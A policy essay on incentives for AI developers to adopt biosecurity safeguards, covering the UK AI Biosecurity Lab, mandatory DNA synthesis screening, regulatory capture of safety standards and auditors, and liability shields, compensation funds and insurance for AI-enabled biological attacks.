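In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the first organization of its kind in the world. The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

The government is contributing £100 million. According to its announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits (prepaid use of its models), along with access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support.

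Google DeepMind has promised research partnerships and says it will try to offer trusted access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will share its models and expertise. The lab will work with the agencies responsible for human health, animal health and defense science, and with the medicines regulator, which must decide how to treat drugs designed by AI. It will also support the UK's national biosecurity centers, a billion-pound network described in the government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*.

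The developers are giving far more than they receive. The announcement includes no test sets or classifiers for them, and does not require safeguards in return. The AI Security Institute will still test models, and received another £120 million in the same package. A further £65 million will go to biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, which will protect the public from all sorts of outbreaks, including those unrelated to AI.

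The gift probably costs the companies less than its stated value. If running a model costs OpenAI 40% of what it charges, £100 million in credits would cost it £40 million, and less if the lab doesn't use them all. The companies also benefit because the lab's scientists will learn to work with their models and may later pay for them, and its specialists can tell them where the models fail. A laboratory that uses AI to develop vaccines is also good publicity for an industry that many people associate with bioweapons. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford of Anthropic, formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser, as saying the lab's work would "contribute to the safe deployment of AI".

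The companies may also want better defenses, or hope to discourage stricter rules. The lab is weak evidence that shared tools lead developers to adopt safeguards, because both companies already had safeguards. It does suggest that developers will contribute to public defenses without a liability shield or faster approval. But a government that depends on companies for up to two-thirds of a laboratory's announced resources may find it awkward to demand much else from them.

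### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening is the shared defense that AI developers have supported most publicly. A company that receives an order for synthetic DNA compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

Free software makes the first step in screening DNA orders cheaper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers an open-source screening program called the Common Mechanism. SecureDNA, another free system, uses encryption so that a supplier can check an order without revealing its contents or seeing the full list of dangerous sequences.

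Free software doesn't remove the other drawbacks of screening, however. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, says screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a paying customer. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he explains that a supplier that skips screening may then win the order. His industry has had a voluntary screening group since 2009, but he wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

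On June 4, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined him and many scientists in a letter asking for the same thing. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organize the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories want suppliers to check orders and customers, and to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the screening. They want similar rules for the makers of DNA synthesis machines. They call the evidence of AI's current effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed", but argue that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI.

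The letter was easy for AI executives to sign. Mandatory screening would protect them against misuse of their own models and their competitors', DNA suppliers would pay for it, and the letter doesn't ask for any rules on AI models. But it would be unfair to treat the letter as merely an attempt to shift the burden to suppliers, because the heads of two DNA suppliers also signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have elsewhere asked for rules on models.

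On November 5, the White House issued a national screening policy that covers some buyers of synthetic DNA and RNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will check the screening software and test it with simulated attacks. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's laboratory, will have to block jobs that an approved screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

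The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy will probably affect many of the university laboratories that make biological design tools, because they need synthetic DNA to test their designs. But it covers the laboratories' purchases, not the models they release, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories and companies. A supplier that sells only to privately funded customers still has little reason to pay for screening.

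Congress could close that gap with the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers. It would also create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The letter's signatories had wanted Congress to act before its session ended. By mid-November, the Nuclear Threat Initiative was urging lawmakers to combine the bill with a similar one in the House and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

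*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that an American law could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, because they want to keep selling to American customers. That seems plausible for large suppliers, but an attacker would look for one that didn't need American business.

### Does screening replace safeguards on models?

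A developer might argue that if DNA suppliers screen out dangerous orders, what an AI model tells people matters less. Suppose screening stopped half of all attacks in the worked example. The yearly chance of an attack would fall from 1% to 0.5% without the developer's first safeguard, and from 0.6% to 0.3% with it. The safeguard would then be worth $30 million a year to the developer instead of $60 million. Even full immunity would be worth only $75 million, so it would no longer justify spending $100 million.

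The public should still want the safeguard, which would prevent an expected $1 billion of damage a year and cost a tenth of that. But good screening could make developers less willing to adopt it. This is a reason to combine mandatory screening with stronger incentives for AI developers, or with a requirement that they adopt the safeguard.

The calculation changes if AI models can help people get around the screening, because the safeguard and the screening can then make each other more useful. Suppose screening stopped half of attacks when the model had a safeguard, but only a fifth when it didn't. The chance of an attack would be 0.3% with the safeguard and 0.8% without it. The safeguard would be worth $75 million to the developer, more than it would be worth if there were no screening.

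There is some evidence for this second possibility. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless suppliers improve them. Gammack worries that AI could redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in a database. New laboratory techniques also mean that checking only long pieces of DNA is no longer enough. Sentinel Bio's staff admit that screening might become less reliable than they had hoped, which carries some weight because the organization has long championed screening.

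Sentinel Bio's goal for 2030 is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Meeting that goal would still leave gaps, because an attacker needs only one supplier that falls short. Monrad and colleagues also say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. Screening and model safeguards are best treated as complements, because screening can't stop someone who gets a pathogen another way, while a model's safeguards might block help with other parts of that person's plan.

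### What stops developers from sharing?

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A court is unlikely to object to a common set of test questions, but the leading developers could look like a cartel if they agreed not to offer a certain feature or all refused to serve the same customer. They could reduce this risk by sharing information through a neutral body and letting each company decide for itself how to respond to a warning.

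Companies also worry about trade secrets. A detailed account of how someone got past a classifier may show competitors how the classifier works, and would show attackers how to get past it again. Developers can share less, such as enough information to recognize a banned user but not that user's conversations. Encryption like SecureDNA's might let two companies check their lists of banned users for matches without showing each other the full lists.

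Monrad and colleagues want DNA suppliers to disclose little enough that a criminal can't tell which of them might let an order through. That makes sense, but it also makes it harder for the public to find out which companies are careless. The best compromise is probably an official tester that sees the full results and publishes only a summary.

In cybersecurity, Congress addressed some of the legal obstacles to sharing through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that shares signs of a cyberattack as the law prescribes is protected from lawsuits over the sharing, including under federal antitrust law. It doesn't lose trade secret protection by giving the information to the government, and the public can't obtain that information through freedom of information requests. Before sharing, the company must remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

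The Act might protect a developer that reported an attempt to steal its model weights, but it wasn't written to cover reports about a user who asks suspicious questions about a virus. Congress also let it lapse on October 1, 2025, and revived it that November with an extension of less than three months. Companies are unlikely to build a permanent sharing system around a legal protection that can expire during a budget dispute.

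Two bills introduced in September 2026 could help create channels for sharing biological warnings. One would direct the Department of Homeland Security to identify the organizations through which biotechnology companies exchange security information and to ensure they are included in national planning. The summary in the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* mentions no new protection from lawsuits for companies that share information.

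Congress could add that protection with little harm to victims, since it would cover only passing on a warning. A developer that ignored a warning about a user should remain as easy to sue as before.

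## How could developers come to control the conditions they must meet?

Every reward for safeguards depends on someone deciding which safeguards count and checking that developers have them. A developer that controls either step can collect the reward while doing very little. It might help write an easy standard, hire a lenient auditor or do the checking itself. It might also become so useful to the government that officials hesitate to be strict.

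### What counts as capture?

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation themselves, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A rule can be worth a lot of money to a few firms while costing each member of the public too little to be worth fighting. Economists call the result regulatory capture, but they disagree about how much the term covers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's very broad definition of capture as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". This definition would include almost any successful lobbying, good or bad.

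*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) sets a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture has to show that a rule serves the industry instead of the public interest, and that the industry intended this and worked to bring it about. Industry support for a rule is therefore not enough to show capture. The AI executives who asked Congress for mandatory DNA screening would benefit from it, but so would the public. This definition covers rules that an industry weakens or blocks as well as rules that keep out its competitors.

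Experts on AI policy seem to worry more about weak rules than about rules that keep out competitors. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts' main concerns were a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that emphasizes some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems get policymakers' attention. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' management of the information policymakers receive. These are informed impressions from before the events of 2026, and they don't prove that the industry captured any particular rule.

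Regulatory capture is hard to prove. President Trump's June 2026 order gave the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in a draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who says that Trump delayed signing the stricter draft after the industry objected. If he is right, the industry had influence, but proving capture would also require showing that 90 days would have served the public better. That is plausible for slow biological tests but not obvious for every model.

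### Writing the standard

*Law Proofing the Future* gives three reasons why AI is prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognize how little they know ask the companies for help. Independent experts are even scarcer in biosecurity, because a good standard needs people who understand both virology and language models, and many of them work for developers or for organizations that sell tests to developers.

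A large company could use its influence to make a standard too easy to meet, or to add costs that hurt smaller rivals more. If a standard required $10 million of biological testing a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, and 10% for one with sales of $100 million.

In a 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI warned that large firms can absorb the cost of complying with rules but young companies often can't. But in August 2026 it asked California to expand SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic AI risks, by requiring companies to monitor models during development and to strengthen their cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company specializing in AI controls, as saying that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established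 firms. Kimura sees no contradiction in thinking that the rules may also be necessary.

Ball is right about that, but the moat is a weaker objection to SB 53 than it sounds, because the law's main duties apply only to large companies. It would become a serious problem if the state extended those duties to start-ups. Ball adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory moats in recent decades, and that other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and media companies, might also try to influence a central AI regulator. This makes a moat less likely, though past behavior is a less reliable guide now that the leading companies are asking for rules.

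Companies can also write the first draft of a law. In 2026 Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft federal AI safety bill, and someone leaked it to the press. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said lawmakers had wanted to see the company's proposals written as a bill. The draft would override some state laws but leave state courts' liability rules in place. Anthropic wanted it to let the Commerce Department, with support from an independent evaluator, ask a court to block a dangerous model. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* objects that a weak draft could become the starting point for negotiations. Cimino conceded that the draft needed improvement and promised to revise the section on state laws.

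Offering Congress a draft is not capture, because Congress can rewrite it. But a company's draft determines which options lawmakers consider first, much like the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' experts described. Publishing drafts when companies submit them would give critics an equal chance to respond. Publication would also help with standards that officials write themselves. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the White House to release its secret framework for reviewing frontier models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

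Inviting public comments may not be enough to keep developers from controlling a standard. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that federal agencies tended to change their rules to suit businesses that commented, but not other commenters. The group drafting a biosecurity standard therefore needs members who can challenge the companies' technical claims. The signed text of California's SB 813 requires working groups on standards to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose a proposal designed to favor one of them, but they all benefit from a standard that is cheap to meet. The law doesn't require the groups to include anyone from public health or virology, though the state could invite them.

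### What do the companies' positions on California's laws reveal?

Both leading developers endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, California's two laws on AI auditors. Anthropic did so in August 2026 and OpenAI hours before the governor signed them on September 9, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Two weeks earlier, the Business Software Alliance, to which OpenAI belongs, had written to oppose SB 813.

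The Alliance argued that the state should decide which uses of AI need an audit before it starts designating auditors. It also complained that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for auditors and does not require anyone to validate their methods. Its call for tougher auditor requirements suggests that it was not only trying to weaken oversight. But the Alliance also preferred that companies assess their own risks, and it welcomed amendments that removed the state's power to write safety standards.

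Those amendments are the best evidence of industry influence over the bill. Trade groups asked for changes, lawmakers made them, and the companies ended up with fewer potential duties. It is less clear whether the public lost out. The proposed state commission might have written poor standards for biology, but the state has no clear way to write good ones without it. This is a possible but unproven case of capture under the strict definition.

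OpenAI's endorsement is ambiguous for a similar reason. The company announced it after the bill had passed, when it no longer required much. But Lehane complained in the announcement that frontier developers "largely set their own rules", and the company's support for compulsory audits in Illinois suggests that it would accept some outside control. A stronger test would be whether it supported a biological standard that its own models might fail.

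### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers, including biological ones, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor would also assess the monitoring, and an independent board committee would receive the results. Trump called this self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

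The accord leaves the standards to the companies. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reports that they promised to hold meetings and work out safety standards and good practices themselves. The accord names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) notes that it also doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. The accord does omit these definitions, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favor accredited firms like hers.

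The schedule increases the companies' control. They agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, but have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired before the standards are adopted may have little to measure a company against except the company's own plans. A developer that dislikes the auditor's early findings can also take them into account when it sets its standards.

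No law requires these standards, so the companies have not captured a legal requirement, but the standards could still gain legal force. The accord suggests that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law eventually, and lawmakers might then adopt whatever the companies were already doing. Courts also consider industry practice. If six leading developers agreed on a weak biological safeguard, each could point to the others in its defense after an attack. The companies would then have some legal protection that no legislature had voted for.

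### Choosing the checker

Even a good standard achieves little if the auditor ignores violations. Hopkins and colleagues objected to the 2025 version of SB 813 because it would have encouraged "forum shopping", in which developers look for the certifier with the lowest requirements. In the worked example, full immunity was worth $150 million a year to the developer. If a strict certifier required both safeguards, at $110 million a year, and a lenient one accepted weaker measures costing $20 million, the developer could save $90 million a year by choosing the lenient one.

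Hopkins and colleagues propose a single official standard, which would stop certifiers from competing over what the standard contains. Certifiers could still compete over how hard they look for violations. An auditor addresses this pressure in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would protect firms that do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't".

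The best evidence on how to solve the rest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), in which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, a plant chose and paid the auditor that measured its pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers revisited some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

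Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. It also led plants to cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution typically varied among them), with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

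The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the central fund. Pollution is also easier to audit than biosecurity because a chimney's emissions can be checked against a numerical limit, whereas an auditor applying a vague standard could honestly call a mediocre classifier adequate. The result would transfer best to tests that give numbers, such as how often a model refuses disguised requests for help with a dangerous virus. A second team could repeat such a test on a saved copy of the model for much less than a laboratory trial would cost.

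SB 813 includes only a weak form of these protections. It lets a developer choose an independent verification organization and pay it "at reasonable market rates", provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The rule prevents a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor that writes a harsh report may still lose next year's contract. The same pressure probably led Gujarat's auditors to favor the plants they audited. SB 813 also doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditors' tests. Auditors must send the state yearly summaries of their methods, but these would not reveal that an auditor had applied a good method carelessly.

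The state could go further when it writes its criteria, because SB 813 directs it to consider whether financial relationships affect an auditor's judgment. For instance, it might limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organizations that evaluate AI, want standard contract terms to make it harder to shop for a favorable auditor, and urge research into other ways of paying auditors. They also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

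Assigning auditors at random would be harder in a voluntary scheme than it was in Gujarat, because developers could refuse. In the worked example, a developer assigned the strict certifier would still gain $40 million a year from immunity, so it would stay. If the certifier demanded $160 million of safeguards, the developer would leave. It should not then be able to return for another random assignment, or it could keep trying until it got the lenient certifier. Developers may also be able to choose among states. A WilmerHale review on Mondaq lists California, Connecticut and Virginia as states with laws on independent verification of AI.

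### When the company checks itself

A regulator with too few experts can let a company's employees do part of the regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft makers. Some Boeing engineers act on the FAA's behalf when they check that a new plane meets the agency's safety rules.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false data from a sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and concluded in its 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, that Boeing's dual-role employees had conflicts of interest and had sometimes failed to pass on important information. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond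 when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Some of these employees knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.

Pressure from the employer probably explains some of this. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the dual-role employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But the committee found that FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor. Taking the work back from Boeing would not have been enough if senior officials still deferred to the company.

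AI regulation already relies on companies' own staff. Developers run most of the biological tests described in their published safety reports, and the White House accord assigns an internal team to find and fix faults. Using internal staff makes sense for routine work because outsiders could not watch every training run. The danger comes when a government treats the team's conclusion as its own and grants a liability shield or fast approval based on it.

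After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee it delegates authority to, and banned companies from interfering with those employees' work. An AI regulator could likewise approve a developer's biosecurity testers, ban the developer from interfering with them, and give them a direct way to report to the government. The regulator should also make the most important decisions itself, such as whether a new model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards than earlier models had. The developer's testers would supply the evidence, and government experts would repeat a sample of the tests.

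### Depending on the companies

Regulators also need models to test, computing power to run the tests and staff who understand the results. If developers provide these for free, officials have to consider what a company might withdraw after an unfavorable finding. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which will rely heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, is not a regulator, so the main risk there is that its scientists become reluctant to criticize its donors. The risk would be greater for a body that decided whether those companies had earned a reward.

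A legislature could reduce this dependence by requiring companies to provide what they now give voluntarily. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had to pay $20 million a year, the total would be $120 million, twelve times the current budget of the government's AI testing center. The companies would have no say over how the center spent the money and could not stop paying after a bad result. A legal right to test models would protect the center from losing access to them. A body like the British lab, which needs the models for its own research, would benefit from multiyear contracts with more than one supplier.

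People who move between government and industry are harder to replace. Matt Clifford, for instance, advised the British prime minister on AI before joining Anthropic. There is no evidence that this affected his advice, but an official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to offend it. AB 1405 handles part of the problem. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that an auditor can't assign people to audit work they were responsible for at the developer in the previous 12 months. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move from auditors to developers too.

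A tester kept away from frontier models by a two-year waiting period may know little about the newest ones. Barring people only from cases involving their former employer would preserve more of their knowledge, because they could still work on other companies' models.

### Using the industry's knowledge without giving it control

The usual reply to these worries is that excluding the industry would leave regulators ignorant, and in biosecurity this is a strong argument. OpenAI and Anthropic see how people try to get past their safeguards. An official who never talked to them might require a filter that attackers learned to evade months ago, or unknowingly block harmless questions from vaccine researchers.

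A company can contribute what it knows without having a vote on the conditions it must meet. It can describe attacks on its models, suggest tests, report what safeguards cost and point out factual errors in a draft audit. Officials can publish its advice and their reasons for accepting or rejecting it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They can also pay outside biologists and small developers to review the same draft, since those groups rarely have staff to spare. None of this requires letting the company set the passing score, choose its auditor or learn in advance which results will be rechecked.

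These protections would slow the process and cost money, so it makes sense to match them to the size of the reward. An auditor the developer chose and paid may be enough when the only reward is a shorter queue for testing. Immunity from lawsuits would justify randomly assigned auditors and regular rechecks, because a mistake could leave victims with nobody to sue.

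## Who would pay and answer for an attack if developers were protected?

A lawsuit after a biological attack can compensate the victims and reveal facts that a company would rather keep private, and the threat of one gives developers a financial reason to be careful. A strong liability shield weakens all three functions, but other institutions could take them over. A fund could pay the victims, insurers could charge careless companies more, and investigators could find out what went wrong. A legislature that grants a shield would have to set up these replacements too.

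### One attack under five rules

Suppose an attacker used a developer's AI model to cause $500 billion of damage. As in the worked example, the developer can pay at most $50 billion. The chances in the table are assumptions, and for simplicity the developer pays either the full $50 billion or nothing.

| Rule | Chance that the developer pays | Average payment to victims | Share of the damage | What victims' lawyers could find out |
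|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30% | $15 billion | 3% | Internal documents, unless the case ends early |
| Audit as evidence | 25% | $12.5 billion | 2.5% | The same, with more attention to the audit |
| Presumption of care | 10% | $5 billion | 1% | Less, because more cases would end early |
| Immunity | None | Nothing | 0% | Very little |
| Immunity plus a compulsory $20 billion fund | None, but the fund always pays | $20 billion | 4% | Very little, because nobody has to prove fault |

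Under all five rules, victims, their insurers and taxpayers bear most of the loss. Even a developer that lost in court and paid everything it could would cover only a tenth of the damage.

The fund would pay more than lawsuits on average, and it would pay every time. If 10,000 people died and the fund paid only their families, each family would get $2 million before costs. With a lawsuit, each would have a 30% chance of getting $5 million and would otherwise get nothing. After lawyers take their share, victims keep roughly half of tort awards by Ball's estimate, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal vaccine injury program. At those rates, victims would receive an average of $7.5 billion in total from lawsuits and $17 billion from the fund.

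But the fund might not deter carelessness. If every developer pays a flat contribution, a company that spends $10 million a year on the second safeguard in the worked example still owes the same amount. It has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, just as under immunity alone.

Basing each developer's contribution on its risk would fix this. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of an attack would owe 1% of a $20 billion fund each year, or $200 million. The first safeguard cuts the chance to 0.6% and the contribution to $120 million, saving the developer $80 million. The second saves another $20 million. Under lawsuits, the same safeguards were worth only $60 million and $15 million, so this fund would deter carelessness better than the courts. But the first safeguard costs $100 million, so adopting it would save the developer money overall only if the fund were larger than $25 billion.

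Nobody can measure a developer's risk that precisely. Officials could charge developers without certain safeguards a much higher rate than developers with them. The difference would work like a tax on missing safeguards, and officials could set it above what the safeguards cost. The contributions would have to be compulsory, since a developer with neither liability protection nor safeguards expects to lose only $150 million a year to lawsuits and would not volunteer to pay $200 million.

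A fund that doesn't require proof of fault might still require proof that AI made a difference to the attack, which may be the hardest part of a lawsuit. If the fund paid after any biological attack, victims would be better off, but developers would object to paying for attacks that had nothing to do with them. A reasonable compromise would be to pay whenever investigators found that the attacker had made substantial use of an advanced model, even if the attack might have succeeded without it.

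### Companies that can't pay

The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a judgment-proof company, one that couldn't pay the damages a court might award. In the worked example, a company with only $100 million to lose would value the first safeguard's effect on its liability at $120,000 a year, even though its model could do as much damage as a richer company's.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the most that commercial insurers could cover at about $20 billion. He thinks that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that much themselves, but is less sure about smaller developers. Even a company with hundreds of billions in assets might be unable to pay for a $500 billion loss.

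Compulsory insurance makes developers pay for the risk of an attack before one happens. Suppose the law required the small company to carry $20 billion of liability insurance. With a 1% chance of an attack each year and a 30% chance of having to pay if one happened, a fair premium would be $60 million a year. If a safeguard cut the chance of an attack to 0.6%, the premium would fall to $36 million. The safeguard would save the company $24 million a year, easily enough to pay for a classifier. If the company couldn't afford even the lower premium, it would have to keep its model off the market.

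Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to control it with deductibles, inspections and higher prices for riskier customers, but they don't always try hard. A 2025 study by legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers covering cyberattacks competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of demanding better security.

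### Insurance for releasing a model's weights

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, propose compulsory insurance for the case that worries them most, in which a model's weights become public. A developer would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe the weights contributed to, no matter who carried out the attack, if it had published them or failed to stop an outsider or employee from taking them. Lawmakers would define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the economic damage, perhaps as a fraction of those from COVID-19.

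Developers would have to insure themselves against this liability or face severe criminal penalties. The premium would depend on the model's biological abilities, and a model that couldn't feasibly lead to a catastrophe would add nothing to it. The law wouldn't specify any tests, but developers would still hire good evaluators because insurers would charge less when they were less uncertain about a model.

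The plan would give companies a strong reason to guard their weights, a reason that a badly written liability shield could weaken. It would also make developers pay to publish a dangerous model, which costs an open-weight developer very little today. If a biological test is wrong, the developer pays the wrong premium, which is a much smaller problem than wrongly granting it immunity.

However, the plan covers only weights that get out, so an attack through a company's own chatbot would fall under ordinary law. Anonymous groups and many foreign developers would ignore the plan. A university laboratory that gives away a capable biological design tool might be unable to afford the premium. If no insurer would sell coverage at any price, the law would in effect ban the release of weights for capable models. Such a ban might be justified, but legislators should decide that openly rather than leave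 it to insurers.

### Would anyone insure an epidemic?

Insurers offer far less coverage than a serious attack would require. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 think-tank paper, cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is 0.6% of the $50 billion in the example. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. More than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and the regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. Fathom, which promotes private AI auditors, paid for the paper, which recommends licensing such auditors.

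The insurance market may not shrink as much as these requests suggest. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) reports that a softening market for liability insurance is making insurers reluctant to exclude AI. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, leading scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". CSIS notes that ordinary liability policies still tend to cover bodily injury caused by a defective AI product.

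But covering an epidemic is very different from covering one injury. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable. Three of them are that insurers can estimate how likely and how large a loss is, that the largest possible loss has a limit, and that different customers' losses don't all arrive together. A biological attack meets none of these three. An epidemic would also bring claims on life, health and business insurance at the same time, which could strain the companies that had insured the developer.

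Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements rather than contracts. They think the clearest new problem is a fault that spreads from one widely used model to many customers. They also discuss the old rule against insuring deliberate wrongdoing, but their example is a company that exaggerates its own use of AI. The rule shouldn't stop a developer from collecting on its insurance when a stranger misuses its model, because the developer did no deliberate wrong.

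Trout expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, and an insurer could use that exclusion to refuse payment if it suspected a foreign government was behind an attack. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over such an exclusion after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. They did not settle the case, worth about $1.4 billion, until January 2024. A legislature that required insurance for biological attacks would need to specify which attacks the insurance covers and who decides whether an attack qualifies.

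In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI coverage by 2030. But they list biological attacks among the risks that need special arrangements, which might include a mutual (an insurer that its customers own), a government guarantee, or catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a disaster occurs. The report's 37 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lead author Cristian Trout, who also wrote the 2025 article, works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has a financial interest in the market's growth.

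According to CSIS, the report outlines a first layer of about $500 million in private insurance and a second layer, funded by the industry, in the low tens of billions. The government would back both, much as it does in the American system for nuclear accidents. A $20 billion fund is therefore within the range that people in the business consider possible, though nobody has created one yet.

In his own article, Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, sold by a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. If six developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe about $3.3 billion for an attack that might involve only one company's model. They would have a strong reason to check each other's safeguards, though they might also agree to go easy on one another. Trout would bar developers from meeting the requirement with a captive, a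 subsidiary that insures its parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, which bring in little outside money or scrutiny unless another insurer takes on part of the risk.

### Finding out what happened

Lawsuits reveal less than people often assume. Ball points out that very few tort cases reach trial because the great majority are dismissed or settled. MGM's $800 million settlement over the Las Vegas shooting, for example, included no admission of liability. Still, victims' lawyers can demand internal documents before trial, and that possibility puts pressure on companies. Immunity would remove most of that pressure.

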